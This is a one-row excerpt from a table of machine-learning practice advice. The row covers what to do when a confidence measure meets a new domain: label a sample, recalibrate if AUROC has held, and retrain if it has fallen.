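| Good results in tested domains, but a new domain in use | Mark a sample from the new domain. Recalibrate if AUROC has held up, and retrain the confidence measure if it has fallen. |
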